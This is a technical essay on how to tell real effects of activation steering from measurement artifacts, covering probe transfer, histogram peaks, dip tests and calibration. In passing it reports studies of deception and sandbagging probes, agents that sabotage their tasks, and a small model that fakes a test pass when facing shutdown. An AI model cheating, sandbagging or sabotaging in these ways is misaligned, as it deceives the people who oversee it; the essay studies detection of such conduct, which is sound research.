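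The subtraction works only if both runs use the same text, because otherwise $h_L$ differs for other reasons. If the researcher steers at several layers, every vector added at that token must be subtracted. Even then, a nonzero $r$ may have nothing to do with honesty, since later layers respond to almost any large disturbance. The researcher can measure that general response by adding random vectors of the same length instead.

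A second option is to save the steered model's text, switch the steering off, and have the model read the text while the classifier reads its activations. The added vector is then gone, so a change in score must come from the words. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a LessWrong post of June 2026, uses a direction for "authorised action" that is exactly perpendicular to a direction for calmness, so steering along one should not directly change the projection onto the other. But when the author ran the steered responses back through the model, their activations had shifted by 7.2 along the authorisation direction and by 3.4 along the calmness direction. The steering had changed the text in a way that the angle between the vectors didn't predict.

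Re-reading misses changes that don't show in the text, such as a greater willingness to lie in a model that has had no occasion to. The activations also come from a model reading the answer, and they may differ from those of the model that wrote it. The prompt above the text matters too. In the tests by von Klinski and colleagues, the logistic version of the honesty-instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, and 0.438 when the true answers followed the role-play prompt as well. Steered and unsteered answers should therefore have the same prompt above them.

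The third option is a separate text classifier, such as another language model acting as a judge. It shares no activations with the steered model, but it has its own biases. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), judges' scores for sycophancy, or flattery of the user, rose with response length, with rank correlations as high as 0.548 within one category. The judges may have rewarded length, or longer answers may have contained more flattery, and the data were not enough to separate the two. If steering changes response length, a change in the judge's score is ambiguous in the same way. Judges also disagree with each other. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, two judges had a kappa of 0.44 on whether the model had cheated, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A text classifier is also limited to the model's outputs, which are often not enough to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

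Re-reading and an outside judge work well together because they share few weaknesses. A stylistic change in the text can still mislead both, so the length and format controls remain necessary.

### How probes do on new conditions

Probes also failed on new conditions in the post on cheating. In its scenario, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, has one attempt left at an impossible coding test, faces shutdown if it fails, and has a way to fake a pass. The author trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would cheat. The 17 conditions were three versions of the scenario under various steering settings. The probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 with a random split that mixed the conditions, but 0.49 to 0.52 when the author left a whole condition out of the training data.

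The author's explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise the conditions. This is plausible, because cheating rates ranged from 0% to 56% across conditions. Based on the rates in the post, and assuming equal numbers of runs per condition, a classifier that recognised the condition and returned its cheating rate would have an AUROC of about 0.75. That would account for most, but not all, of the probes' apparent success.

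The near-chance result is less informative about the model. If all the runs in a condition shared one prompt, their activations at the prompt's last token would be identical, and no probe could rank them. The result also comes from one author's work on one small model, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. But the gap between the two ways of splitting the data is a good reason to hold out whole conditions.

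A probe can fail with a much smaller change of data, even on new examples from the same dataset. In *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on a medical model that reads chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.792 on the test split. The researchers then fixed their protocol and ran the probe once on 650 patients who appeared nowhere else in the study. Its AUROC was 0.458, with a 95% interval of 0.414 to 0.512. The new patients came from the same X-ray collection, so a new hospital or labelling system can't explain the drop. The model itself behaved much as before, since replacing the X-ray left its answer unchanged in 94.0% of new cases, compared with 95.2% on the test split. The result comes from a single probe, in a side analysis within a study of something else.

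Classifiers don't always fail. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes for falsehood on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on innocent steps, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after sabotage began than either a separate monitoring model, Kimi K3, or the agent's own reports. But every probe was much worse on the smallest model in each family, so a classifier that works in a large model needs to be tested again in a small one. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets when they use only the main directions along which activations vary as a model takes on different roles.

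When a probe fails on new data, the model's activations may still contain the information it was trained to detect. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95. The activations separated honest from deceptive answers well in all three, but along a different direction from the one the original probe had learned.

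### When the held-out classifier does not move

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards honesty and a held-out classifier shows no change. A defender of the steering method could reasonably reply that the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.606, was too weak to detect a change.

Before a classifier is used to test steering, it has to detect natural cases of the property in unsteered text from the same setting as the test. For honesty, this means collecting true answers and lies from the unsteered model on the same kinds of question, with length and format balanced, and checking that the classifier ranks them correctly. This also catches classifiers that rank them backwards, such as Jayabahu's probe with an AUROC of 0.080, which would score an increase in honesty as a decrease.

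The natural cases should include near misses. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a general deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, although a probe trained on overt lies classified that answer correctly. The general probe may have been responding to whether the model departed from its assigned role.

If a classifier fails to qualify, a method from Clymer and colleagues can help explain why. They tune a model on a few hundred examples from the target data, after removing cues that give away the answer, and use its accuracy to estimate what is achievable. If a classifier trained this way succeeds, the original one transferred badly and the researcher can replace it. On the sandbagging data, Yoo and Skapars raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.869 by training on the target. If the new classifier also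 fails, the property may not be readable at that layer, and a lack of movement there is not evidence about whether the steering worked.

Once the held-out classifier has qualified, four results are possible. The table applies when both classifiers read either the saved text through the unsteered model or a later layer with the added vector subtracted.

| Source classifier | Held-out classifier | What the result permits |
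|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | The change extends beyond the source classifier's own measure. This supports a change in the property, as far as the two classifiers share no confound. |
| Moves | Does not move | The edit changed something that the source classifier measures, probably a confound. A change in the property can only be smaller than the test could detect. |
| Does not move | Moves | The property may have changed in a way that the source classifier misses, or the held-out classifier has a confound of its own. A third classifier has to decide. |
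| Does not move | Does not move | There is no evidence of an effect at this strength. The edit may be too weak, or the model may have cancelled it. |

If the held-out classifier has not qualified, the second result permits no conclusion about the property, and the fourth is weaker too.

A claim that steering does not move the held-out classifier's score should also state how large a change the data rule out. The natural difference in score between honest and dishonest text is a useful unit. Suppose that difference is 3 points, and steering changes the average score by 0.1, with a 95% interval from $-0.2$ to $0.4$. The data then rule out an increase of more than about 13% of the natural gap. If the interval instead ran from $-2$ to $2.2$, steering could have closed most of the gap.

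## What does a change from two peaks to one in the projected activations show?

A rise in the average score can mean that steering moved every text a little or a few texts a long way. A histogram of the projections distinguishes the two. To make one, a researcher projects equal numbers of honest and dishonest texts onto the honesty direction and counts how many fall into each narrow range of values. If the direction separates the classes well, the histogram has two peaks, one for each class. After steering, it may have only one.

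There is a good argument that a change from two peaks to one means the model no longer treats the two classes differently. Two peaks with a valley between them mean that intermediate values are rare, as if the model were in one of two states. If earlier experiments have also shown that later layers respond to this projection, then once the peaks merge, those layers receive much the same value for a lie as for an honest answer, so they can't use it to respond differently to the two.

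But the argument also needs two facts that a histogram with one peak doesn't establish. The distributions of the two classes must coincide, and the later layers must have no other direction that carries the same information.

### How far apart two classes can be and still share a peak

In the simplest case, an equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has one peak exactly when their means are at most two standard deviations apart (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017, *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*).

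To see why, put the means at $-a$ and $a$, with a standard deviation of 1. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. At the midpoint, both curves have the same height and the same bend, so the second derivative of the combined density there is

$$g''(0) = \frac{(a^2 - 1)\,e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, this is positive, and the midpoint is a valley with a peak on each side. If $a$ is 1 or less, the midpoint is the top of a single peak.

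Two standard deviations is a large gap. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, although the histogram has only one peak.

Two peaks are better evidence about the number of groups than one peak is. Améndola and colleagues report that a one-dimensional mixture of $k$ normal curves never has more than $k$ peaks, so two real peaks point to at least two groups. A single peak can contain any number of groups. Ray and Lindsay (2005) explain in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* that the data may then come from two normal groups, or from one group whose shape isn't normal. A steering researcher has an easier task because the texts already have labels.

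### Three ways to lose a peak

Suppose the dishonest texts have a mean projection of $-2$ and the honest texts a mean of $2$, each with a standard deviation of 1. The separation $d'$ is 4, and the histogram has two clear peaks. Three different changes would merge the peaks into one. The last column of the table gives the AUROC along the best direction after the change, assuming the activations vary equally in every direction.

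| Change | Means on the old axis | Standard deviation | Peaks | AUROC, old axis | AUROC, best axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±2 | 1 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| The means move closer | ±0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| The spread grows | ±2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| The class difference rotates by 70 degrees | ±0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.998 |

When the means move closer, the model represents the classes more similarly along this axis. But an AUROC of 0.87 is still well above chance, and a threshold at zero would classify 79% of the texts correctly, compared with 98% before.

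If the spread grows instead, the average difference between honest and dishonest texts stays the same, but with more noise around it. A researcher can cause this accidentally by pooling runs made at several steering strengths. Each run is shifted by a different amount, so the peaks merge in the pooled data even though each run still has two.

Rotation is the most misleading case. The class difference is still 4 units long, but only $4 \cos 70° = 1.37$ of it lies along the old axis. The model still separates honest from dishonest text as well as before, but the histogram looks much as it would if the means had moved closer together.

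A peak can also disappear because the mix of classes changes. Ray and Lindsay show that there are two peaks only if the separation is above 2 and each class's share of the data is within certain limits. With a separation of 4, the rarer class keeps its peak until it falls to about 1.3% of the data. The limit rises to 19% at a separation of 3 and 38% at 2.5.

Suppose the separation is 3, and the researcher starts with 100 honest and 100 dishonest answers but discards any that steering has made incoherent. If that removes 80 dishonest answers and no honest ones, 17% of the remaining answers are dishonest, and the histogram has one peak. The AUROC is 0.98 both before and after the answers are discarded. The mix can also shift if the researcher relabels the answers after steering, because a successful intervention leaves few dishonest answers to plot.

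The original peaks may represent something other than honesty. For example, if half the texts in each class are multiple-choice questions and half are conversations, the peaks could correspond to the two formats. Their merging would then mean that the projected activations differ less by format.

### What the edit does to the histogram by itself

Adding one constant vector to every activation cannot merge two peaks at the layer where the researcher adds it. By the score-change identity, every projection changes by the same amount, so the histogram shifts along the axis and keeps its shape, however strong the steering. If two peaks do merge at that layer, the researcher must have treated some inputs differently from others, and some edits that do this always produce a merge.

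Two peaks become one by design when the researcher edits only one class. Braun describes adding the mean difference to the negative examples alone, so that their mean matches the positive mean. In the running example, this moves the dishonest mean from $-2$ to $2$ and puts one peak on top of the other. The peaks merge because the researcher used the labels to choose which examples to shift. Nonlinear methods can also change the shape of the distribution. In *Curveball Steering*, the push depends on where the activation starts, and the distribution of pushes has several peaks.

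Ablation merges the peaks automatically, since it sets every projection to zero. So does pushing every activation to a chosen value $T$, with the formula

$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses to study questions that a model answers wrongly although the right answer is readable from its activations. Every edited projection equals $T$, so the histogram is a single spike. The evidence in that study comes from a comparison of outputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, at one setting of the target, the edit along the answer's direction recovered the answer's first token in 63.7% of cases. Random pushes of the same size did so in 0.6%. The gap says something about the direction, whereas the spike only reflects the formula.

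*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) uses partial ablation, subtracting a fraction of each activation's own projection, which multiplies every projection by the same factor. Removing 60% moves the means from ±2 to ±0.8, as in the first route above, but it also shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.4. The means are still 4 standard deviations apart, so there are still two peaks.

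A plot can easily hide two peaks. Many plotting programs smooth a histogram by spreading each point into a small normal curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 0.7 in both plots, the apparent spread is 1.22 before the edit, and two peaks remain visible. After the edit it is 0.81, which is just enough to merge them. The researcher should therefore scale the bins or the smoothing to the data in each plot.

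### Edits that depend on the projection

Selective methods change only the activations that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, so they can reshape the histogram in more complicated ways. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The goal was to restore honesty or compassion in models whose system prompt told them to be dishonest or dismissive. The researchers averaged the activations over each training response, fitted a logistic probe to these averages, and used the probe's direction for steering and its threshold as the boundary.

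Herbster and colleagues also plotted the projections both averaged over each response and for single tokens. The two plots can look very different because averaging narrows the peaks. Suppose the single-token projections have class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 4, mostly because different words produce different activations. The means are then one standard deviation apart, and the histogram has one peak. If the tokens are independent, averaging 16 of them reduces the standard deviation to 1, so the means are four standard deviations apart and the histogram has two clear peaks. Averaging narrows the peaks less in real text, where neighbouring tokens are correlated. However, Herbster and colleagues report that the classes separated for single tokens as well as for averages. In Llama-3.3-70B, the two classes hardly overlapped for compassion and partly overlapped for honesty.

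A plot of averages can therefore lose a peak just because responses become shorter, even if no token's projection changes. In the same example, cutting responses from 16 tokens to 4 raises the standard deviation of the averages from 1 to 2, which puts the means exactly two standard deviations apart and leaves one peak. Steering does change response length. With strong constant steering towards compassion, Llama's responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Herbster and colleagues measured projections over only the first 50 tokens of each response, which removes most of this problem.

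Their target-projection method leaves a token alone if its projection $\rho$ is at or above the boundary $m$. Otherwise it moves the projection to

$$s = \mu_+ + \alpha\,\sigma_+,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the aligned responses' projections. The mirror-projection method instead replaces a low $\rho$ with $\rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho)$. With $\alpha = 1$, this reflects it across the boundary.

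In the running example the boundary is zero, and both interventions change the projections before the next layer computes anything. Target projection with $\alpha = 0$ sends nearly all the dishonest activations to exactly 2, the middle of the honest peak. Mirror projection with $\alpha = 1$ sends $-2$ to $2$ and $-3$ to $3$, which gives both classes identical distributions and an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

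But different settings worked best. For honesty in Llama, the researchers chose $\alpha = 36$ for target projection and $\alpha = 4$ for mirror projection. In the running example, the first would move dishonest activations to 38 and the second would move the typical one to 14, while the honest peak stayed at 2. The histogram would again have two groups, now in reverse order. The real target is less extreme than it sounds, because $\sigma_+$ comes from averaged responses, and single tokens vary more. The settings that best restored honest behaviour therefore overshoot the honest peak, so behaviour can change without the peaks merging at the edited layer.

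On Llama, neutral tokens also often projected below the honesty boundary, so target projection edited harmless text as well as lies. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 82.2% to 65.8%. When the lower peak vanishes under this method, the method has removed some ordinary activations along with the dishonest ones.

### Merging at later layers and after retraining

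At a later layer, the merge is no longer automatic. A constant vector carried over from the edited layer still shifts the histogram without changing its shape. If the text is the same in both runs, the peaks can merge only because the layers in between responded differently to different inputs. Such a merge is a real fact about the model, although any of the three routes could explain it.

Rotation between layers is a serious possibility. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to report when vectors had been added to its activations, and tracked the effect of adding them at layer 28. The resulting change in the activations had a cosine of about 0.2 with a shared "detection" direction at layer 28, and about 0.75 by layer 41. The experiment tracked the effect of added vectors, not the difference between two classes of text, but it is a reason not to assume that an axis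 found at one layer fits another. Feng and colleagues applied a probe from layer 63 to the input of every layer, before and after editing neurons. If the probe's score falls, the representation could have weakened or rotated away from the probe.

Retraining can move the classes at every layer, and one real case resembles the rotation example. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined safety-trained models after further training on harmless data, which made some of them refuse fewer harmful requests. The study compared a frozen harmfulness probe, which kept the direction found in the original model, with a refitted probe, which learned a new direction from each retrained model.

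At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the frozen probe retained a median of 0.38 of the original separation in the models whose refusal had weakened, while the refitted probe retained 0.67. Letting the probe change direction therefore recovered roughly half of the apparent loss. If the original separation had been a $d'$ of 4, it would have fallen to 1.5 on the frozen axis, where a histogram would have one peak, and to 2.7 on the refitted axis, where it would still have two.

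The result also depended on the token position. At the last token of the request itself, the refitted probe kept its separation between harmful and harmless requests. The retrained models still represented whether a request was harmful, but less of the difference reached the position where they began to answer. A researcher who plotted only the frozen projection at the template's last token might have wrongly concluded that the models no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

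### Hartigan's dip test

The number of bumps in a histogram depends on the width of its bins, so a formal test is better than judging by eye. The usual choice is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985. It uses the cumulative distribution $F_N$, the share of the $N$ projections that lie below each value. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter afterwards. With two peaks, it is steep, then flatter in the valley, then steep again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between $F_N$ and the closest curve $G$ that has the one-peak shape:

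$$\text{Dip}(F_N) = \inf_{G \text{ unimodal}} \; \sup_x |F_N(x) - G(x)|.$$

The dip is 0.25 for two equal spikes. With unlimited data, the running example would have a dip of about 0.046 before any change and exactly zero after each of the three routes in the table, so the test can't distinguish the routes. To judge whether a dip is larger than chance would produce, the researcher compares it with the dips of many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the one-peaked shape that most easily yields large dips.

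Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, point out that the dip depends strongly on sample size. In very large samples, the test rejects a single peak because of deviations too small to matter. Token-level plots can contain tens of thousands of points. The test also assumes independent observations, but tokens from one response resemble each other, so its p-value overstates the evidence against a single peak. In small samples, the test may miss a real valley. A researcher with 40 responses who finds a significant dip before steering and none afterwards hasn't shown that the two distributions differ.

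Di Martino and colleagues propose subtracting the mean dip of uniform samples of the same size from the observed dip, then dividing by the standard deviation of those samples' dips. They describe the resulting score as comparable across sample sizes, which is true when there is one peak. When there are more, by their derivation, the score grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many points from the same two-peaked distribution would double it. The plots before and after the intervention should therefore contain the same number of points even with this correction.

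The dip test also examines only one axis at a time. A researcher who suspects rotation could try many, but testing 4,096 axes at a 5% error rate could produce about 200 false positives. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) therefore uses a much stricter error rate for each axis. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) extends the test to many dimensions with random projections. Both methods are meant for unlabelled data, but steering researchers know which texts are honest, so they can measure the separation directly.

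### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check is to draw a separate histogram for each class, using the same texts, labels and number of tokens per response before and after. If the means have moved closer, the two histograms move towards each other. If the spread has grown, they widen around their old centres. If only the proportion of texts in each class has changed, each histogram keeps its place and shape, but one contains fewer texts. The researcher can then report the means, the standard deviations and $d'$ alongside the pooled plot.

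These histograms can't show whether the class difference shrank or rotated, because either change brings the curves together on the old axis. To find out which happened, the researcher has to fit a new classifier to the activations after the intervention and test it on held-out texts. In the running example, its AUROC would be 0.87 if the means had moved closer together and 0.998 if the difference had rotated.

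But a refitted classifier can also succeed by detecting differences in length or style. The harmful and harmless requests in the fine-tuning study came from different sources, so the researchers repeated the measurement on XSTest, a set of matched safe and unsafe prompts. At the end of the request, the refitted probes retained 0.96 of the separation in the models whose refusal had weakened and 0.99 in the others. This makes a purely stylistic explanation less likely.

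A held-out classifier fixed before the intervention provides an independent axis. If the classes also merge on that axis, the merge isn't peculiar to the source direction. But a fixed classifier, like the source classifier, can miss a difference that has rotated, so it doesn't replace refitting a classifier after the intervention.

A refitted classifier may separate the classes perfectly using information that the model does not use. To test whether the model still treats the classes differently, the researcher therefore also has to compare its behaviour on each. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If these rates stay the same after the peaks merge, the model must be distinguishing the requests in some other way. If it now refuses 50% of both, its behaviour is consistent with the merge, although the merge may not be the cause.

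Herbster and colleagues ran target projection at layer 26 of Llama on all tokens and, at the same strength, on response tokens only. Either way, the rule leaves no response token on the dishonest side of the boundary at that layer. Another language model scored the answers for honesty from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average was 24 with the malicious prompt and 93 with an honest prompt. Steering only the response tokens raised the malicious-prompt average to 42, while steering the prompt's tokens as well raised it to 77. The researchers suggest that editing the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write.

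## How can calibration create an effect that is not there?

Detection rates depend on a threshold and probabilities on a fitted curve, and researchers usually fit both to unsteered activations. If either no longer fits once the model is steered, the misfit can look like an effect of steering.

### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose a lie detector flags every text that scores above 0. Lies score 2 on average and honest texts score $-2$, both with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher steers the model, and every score falls by 3.

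| | Before steering | After steering | After steering, threshold moved to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of lies | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average score of honest texts | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Lies flagged | 98% | 16% | 98% |
| Honest texts flagged | 2% | almost none | 2% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

After steering, the detector still separates lies from honest texts exactly as well as before, and moving the threshold restores the old detection rate. The fall in that rate is therefore not enough to show that steering removed most of the model's deception. At the edited layer, a push of strength 8 along a vector whose cosine with the detector is $-0.37$ is enough to lower the detector's score by about 3.

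A threshold set on one dataset can be wrong for another even when nobody steers the model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) set the thresholds of two probes for unsafe prompts so that each would flag 5% of the harmless prompts in one collection. The probes then flagged 27% and 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The probe that flagged 31% still ranked prompts well. With thresholds suited to XSTest, it caught 50% to 90% of the unsafe prompts at false-alarm rates of 0.2% to 9.8%.

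Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed only the style of the text. They had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, patient language, clinical notes and internet slang. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style and about 0.10 less in the other styles. But for one of the four models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. Steering often changes how a model writes, so a fixed threshold could fail on steered text just because the style changed.

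Selective edits, which act only on one side of a threshold, have the same problem. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a threshold set to select 10% of positions in one text collection selected 3.8% in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. If such an edit has a larger effect on chat, this may be partly because it acts there more often.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) prefer AUROC to accuracy because thresholds are not comparable across probe types or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

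### Standardising with the wrong mean and spread

Many probes read standardised activations. Gao and colleagues, for example, subtract the training mean from each entry of the activation and divide by the training standard deviation:

$$x_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{s_j}.$$

If a researcher recomputes $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ on the steered data, a uniform shift disappears, because the mean moves with the activations. Recomputing can also create an effect. Suppose the lie detector standardises its scores, and discarding incoherent answers reduces the share of lies in the sample from 50% to 10%. The average score falls from 0 to $-1.6$, so a standardised threshold of zero now corresponds to a raw score of $-1.6$. The detector flags 34% of honest texts instead of 2%, although no activation has changed.

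Keeping the training values avoids both problems, but it can exaggerate changes in entries that hardly varied in training. If an entry's standard deviation was 0.05, a steering vector that adds 0.2 shifts the entry by 4 standard deviations.

### Saturated probabilities

The logistic curve that turns scores into probabilities is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. If a score rises from $-1.5$ to $1.5$, the probability rises from 0.18 to 0.82. The same rise of 3 starting from 9.21, where the probability is 0.9999, adds less than 0.0001. If we measured steering by the change in probability, it would appear to work on texts the classifier was unsure about and fail on clear ones, even if it moved every score by the same amount.

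Rounding can make even AUROC misleading. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models run in, probabilities above about 0.998 round to 1, so all scores above roughly 6.2 become tied. If steering adds 10 to every score in the lie-detector example, the class averages become 8 and 12. The AUROC computed from the raw scores is still 0.998, but from the rounded probabilities it is about 0.52. Storing and comparing the raw scores is safer.

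### Activations unlike anything the classifier was fitted on

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) describe a clear case of a tool failing on unfamiliar input. They tried to interpret steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the two strongest features had values of 95.0 and 36.3. For a vector of zeros, the same two features had values of 89.1 and 35.9, so the output mostly reflected constants built into the autoencoder.

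The steering vector was much shorter than an ordinary activation, but lengthening it didn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a large constant component, which the autoencoder's constants are fitted to cancel. Subtracting one average activation from another removes that component, so the steering vector lacks it at any length. A steered activation $h + \alpha v$ still has it, because $h$ does. This failure therefore applies only when the autoencoder is given a steering vector by itself, though steered activations can be unfamiliar to it in other ways.

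Adding a steering vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction, as Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. If the activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, and steering raises the cosine between them to $\gamma$, its length grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. The increase is about 5% at $\gamma = 0.3$ and 40% at $\gamma = 0.7$.

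In seven models, Aparin and Gaintseva found that an activation's length carried almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on raw activations, while probes given only the length performed near chance. Rescaling before classification therefore loses little accuracy, but it can create an artifact. At $\gamma = 0.7$, it shrinks every component perpendicular to the steering vector to 71% of its usual value. A text that scored 3 on an unrelated toxicity probe would score 2.1 and fall below a threshold of 2.5, even though steering had not changed its toxicity component. Part of the shrinkage may affect the model too, since transformers normalise activations before each layer processes them.

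Holding the length constant during steering isn't a safe solution either. At $\gamma = 0.7$, letting the length grow by 20% hardly changed the intended effect but improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved under practical assumptions that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. The theorem concerns exact matches, and possible prompts give only a scattered set of points in activation space, so even a tiny steering change will almost certainly produce a point outside that set. A classifier can still work on a steered activation that lies close to those points, so its distance from them matters more than whether it matches one exactly.

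*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model that was predicting numbers from a normal distribution, moving it from a distribution centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. When the model's predictions averaged 500, they were spread much more widely than its natural predictions around 500. A probe that tracked only the average would have missed the wider spread. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line produced less natural outputs than following the curved surface near which natural activations lie.

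A measure of the outputs can also be used outside the range where it is reliable. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) scaled each steering push to the model's average activation length. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave incorrect answers 53% of the time. A push of one average length raised this to 80% in one direction and 78% in the other. Pushes twice as long gave 80% and 55%. A direction that controlled honesty should raise the error rate one way and lower it the other, so general damage to the text is a plausible explanation. The paper notes that its automatic score, which measures similarity to reference answers, is unreliable on degenerate text.

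### When the claimed behaviour is better calibration

Some interventions aim to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups the $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. A model that always says it is 99% sure and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.19. If it says 80% every time instead, its ECE is zero, but its confidence still gives no clue about which answers are wrong.

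This improvement is limited. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), falls from 0.196 to 0.160. A model that perfectly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones could reach zero.

Temperature scaling can make this kind of correction without access to the activations. It divides the model's scores for the possible answers by one number, $T$, before converting them to probabilities. With two options, $T = 3.3$ turns 99% confidence into 80%. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy can't change. Any intervention said to improve calibration should do better than temperature scaling.

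Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report large improvements in both accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, they train a small network to predict from the activations how far the model's probability is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. They then add the predicted correction to the probability:

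$$p'_j \propto \max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\ 0),$$

where $\tilde r_j$ is the predicted correction, centred so that the corrections for a question add up to zero, and $\gamma$ sets their strength. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but it changes the answer probabilities and leaves the activations alone.

CORAL improved accuracy by 10% and ECE by 50% on average across three models of about 7 billion parameters. On four benchmarks not used in training, the average improvements were 14% and 49%. The 10% is a relative gain, which in the detailed results is about 6 percentage points over ordinary few-shot prompting. About four fifths of that gain comes from one of the three benchmarks, a reading test called RACE.

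Two results for the Mistral model show what rescaling could and could not match:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy with CORAL | ECE before | ECE with CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 61.4% | 74.9% | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 81.2% | 82.4% | 0.329 | 0.031 |

On RACE, calibration was already good and accuracy rose by 13.5 points, a gain that temperature scaling could not have produced. The activations must have contained information about the right answer that the model's probabilities did not reflect. On HellaSwag, accuracy hardly changed while ECE fell by 91%, and temperature scaling might have achieved much of that reduction. Miao and colleagues compared CORAL with few-shot prompting and three other methods, but not with temperature scaling, so their results don't show how much of the calibration gain required the activations.

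Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, show how much rescaling can do. They compared ways of estimating whether a model's answers to questions with images and audio are correct. The methods' scores had different scales, so the researchers first stretched each set to run from 0 to 1. They then tried Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from score to probability, using separate validation questions. The results for answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite include the following, with AUROC averaged over four question types:

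| Source of the confidence score | ECE, stretched to 0–1 | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among six sampled answers | 0.292 | 0.059 | 0.59 |
| UMPIRE, which uses internal states | 0.632 | 0.013 | 0.58 |
| The model chooses one of five confidence levels | 0.251 | 0.009 | 0.52 |
| The model estimates the chance that it is right | 0.252 | 0.007 | 0.58 |

UMPIRE looked by far the worst calibrated before Platt scaling, but afterwards it was much better calibrated than agreement among answers. Ghinassi and colleagues conclude that most of the large differences in ECE came from the scales of the scores. The model's own stated confidence was still the best calibrated after scaling. But its five-level version had an AUROC of only 0.52, so its ECE of 0.009 is little evidence that it is useful. A method that assigned every answer the average accuracy would also have an excellent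 ECE.

Platt scaling reduced the ECE of every method tested on Gemini's answers by about 75% or more. This result isn't directly comparable with CORAL's, because CORAL started from the model's actual probabilities and so had less arbitrary scaling to correct. Still, a 50% reduction in ECE is not by itself evidence that a method has found new information.

### Telling a calibration artifact from a real change

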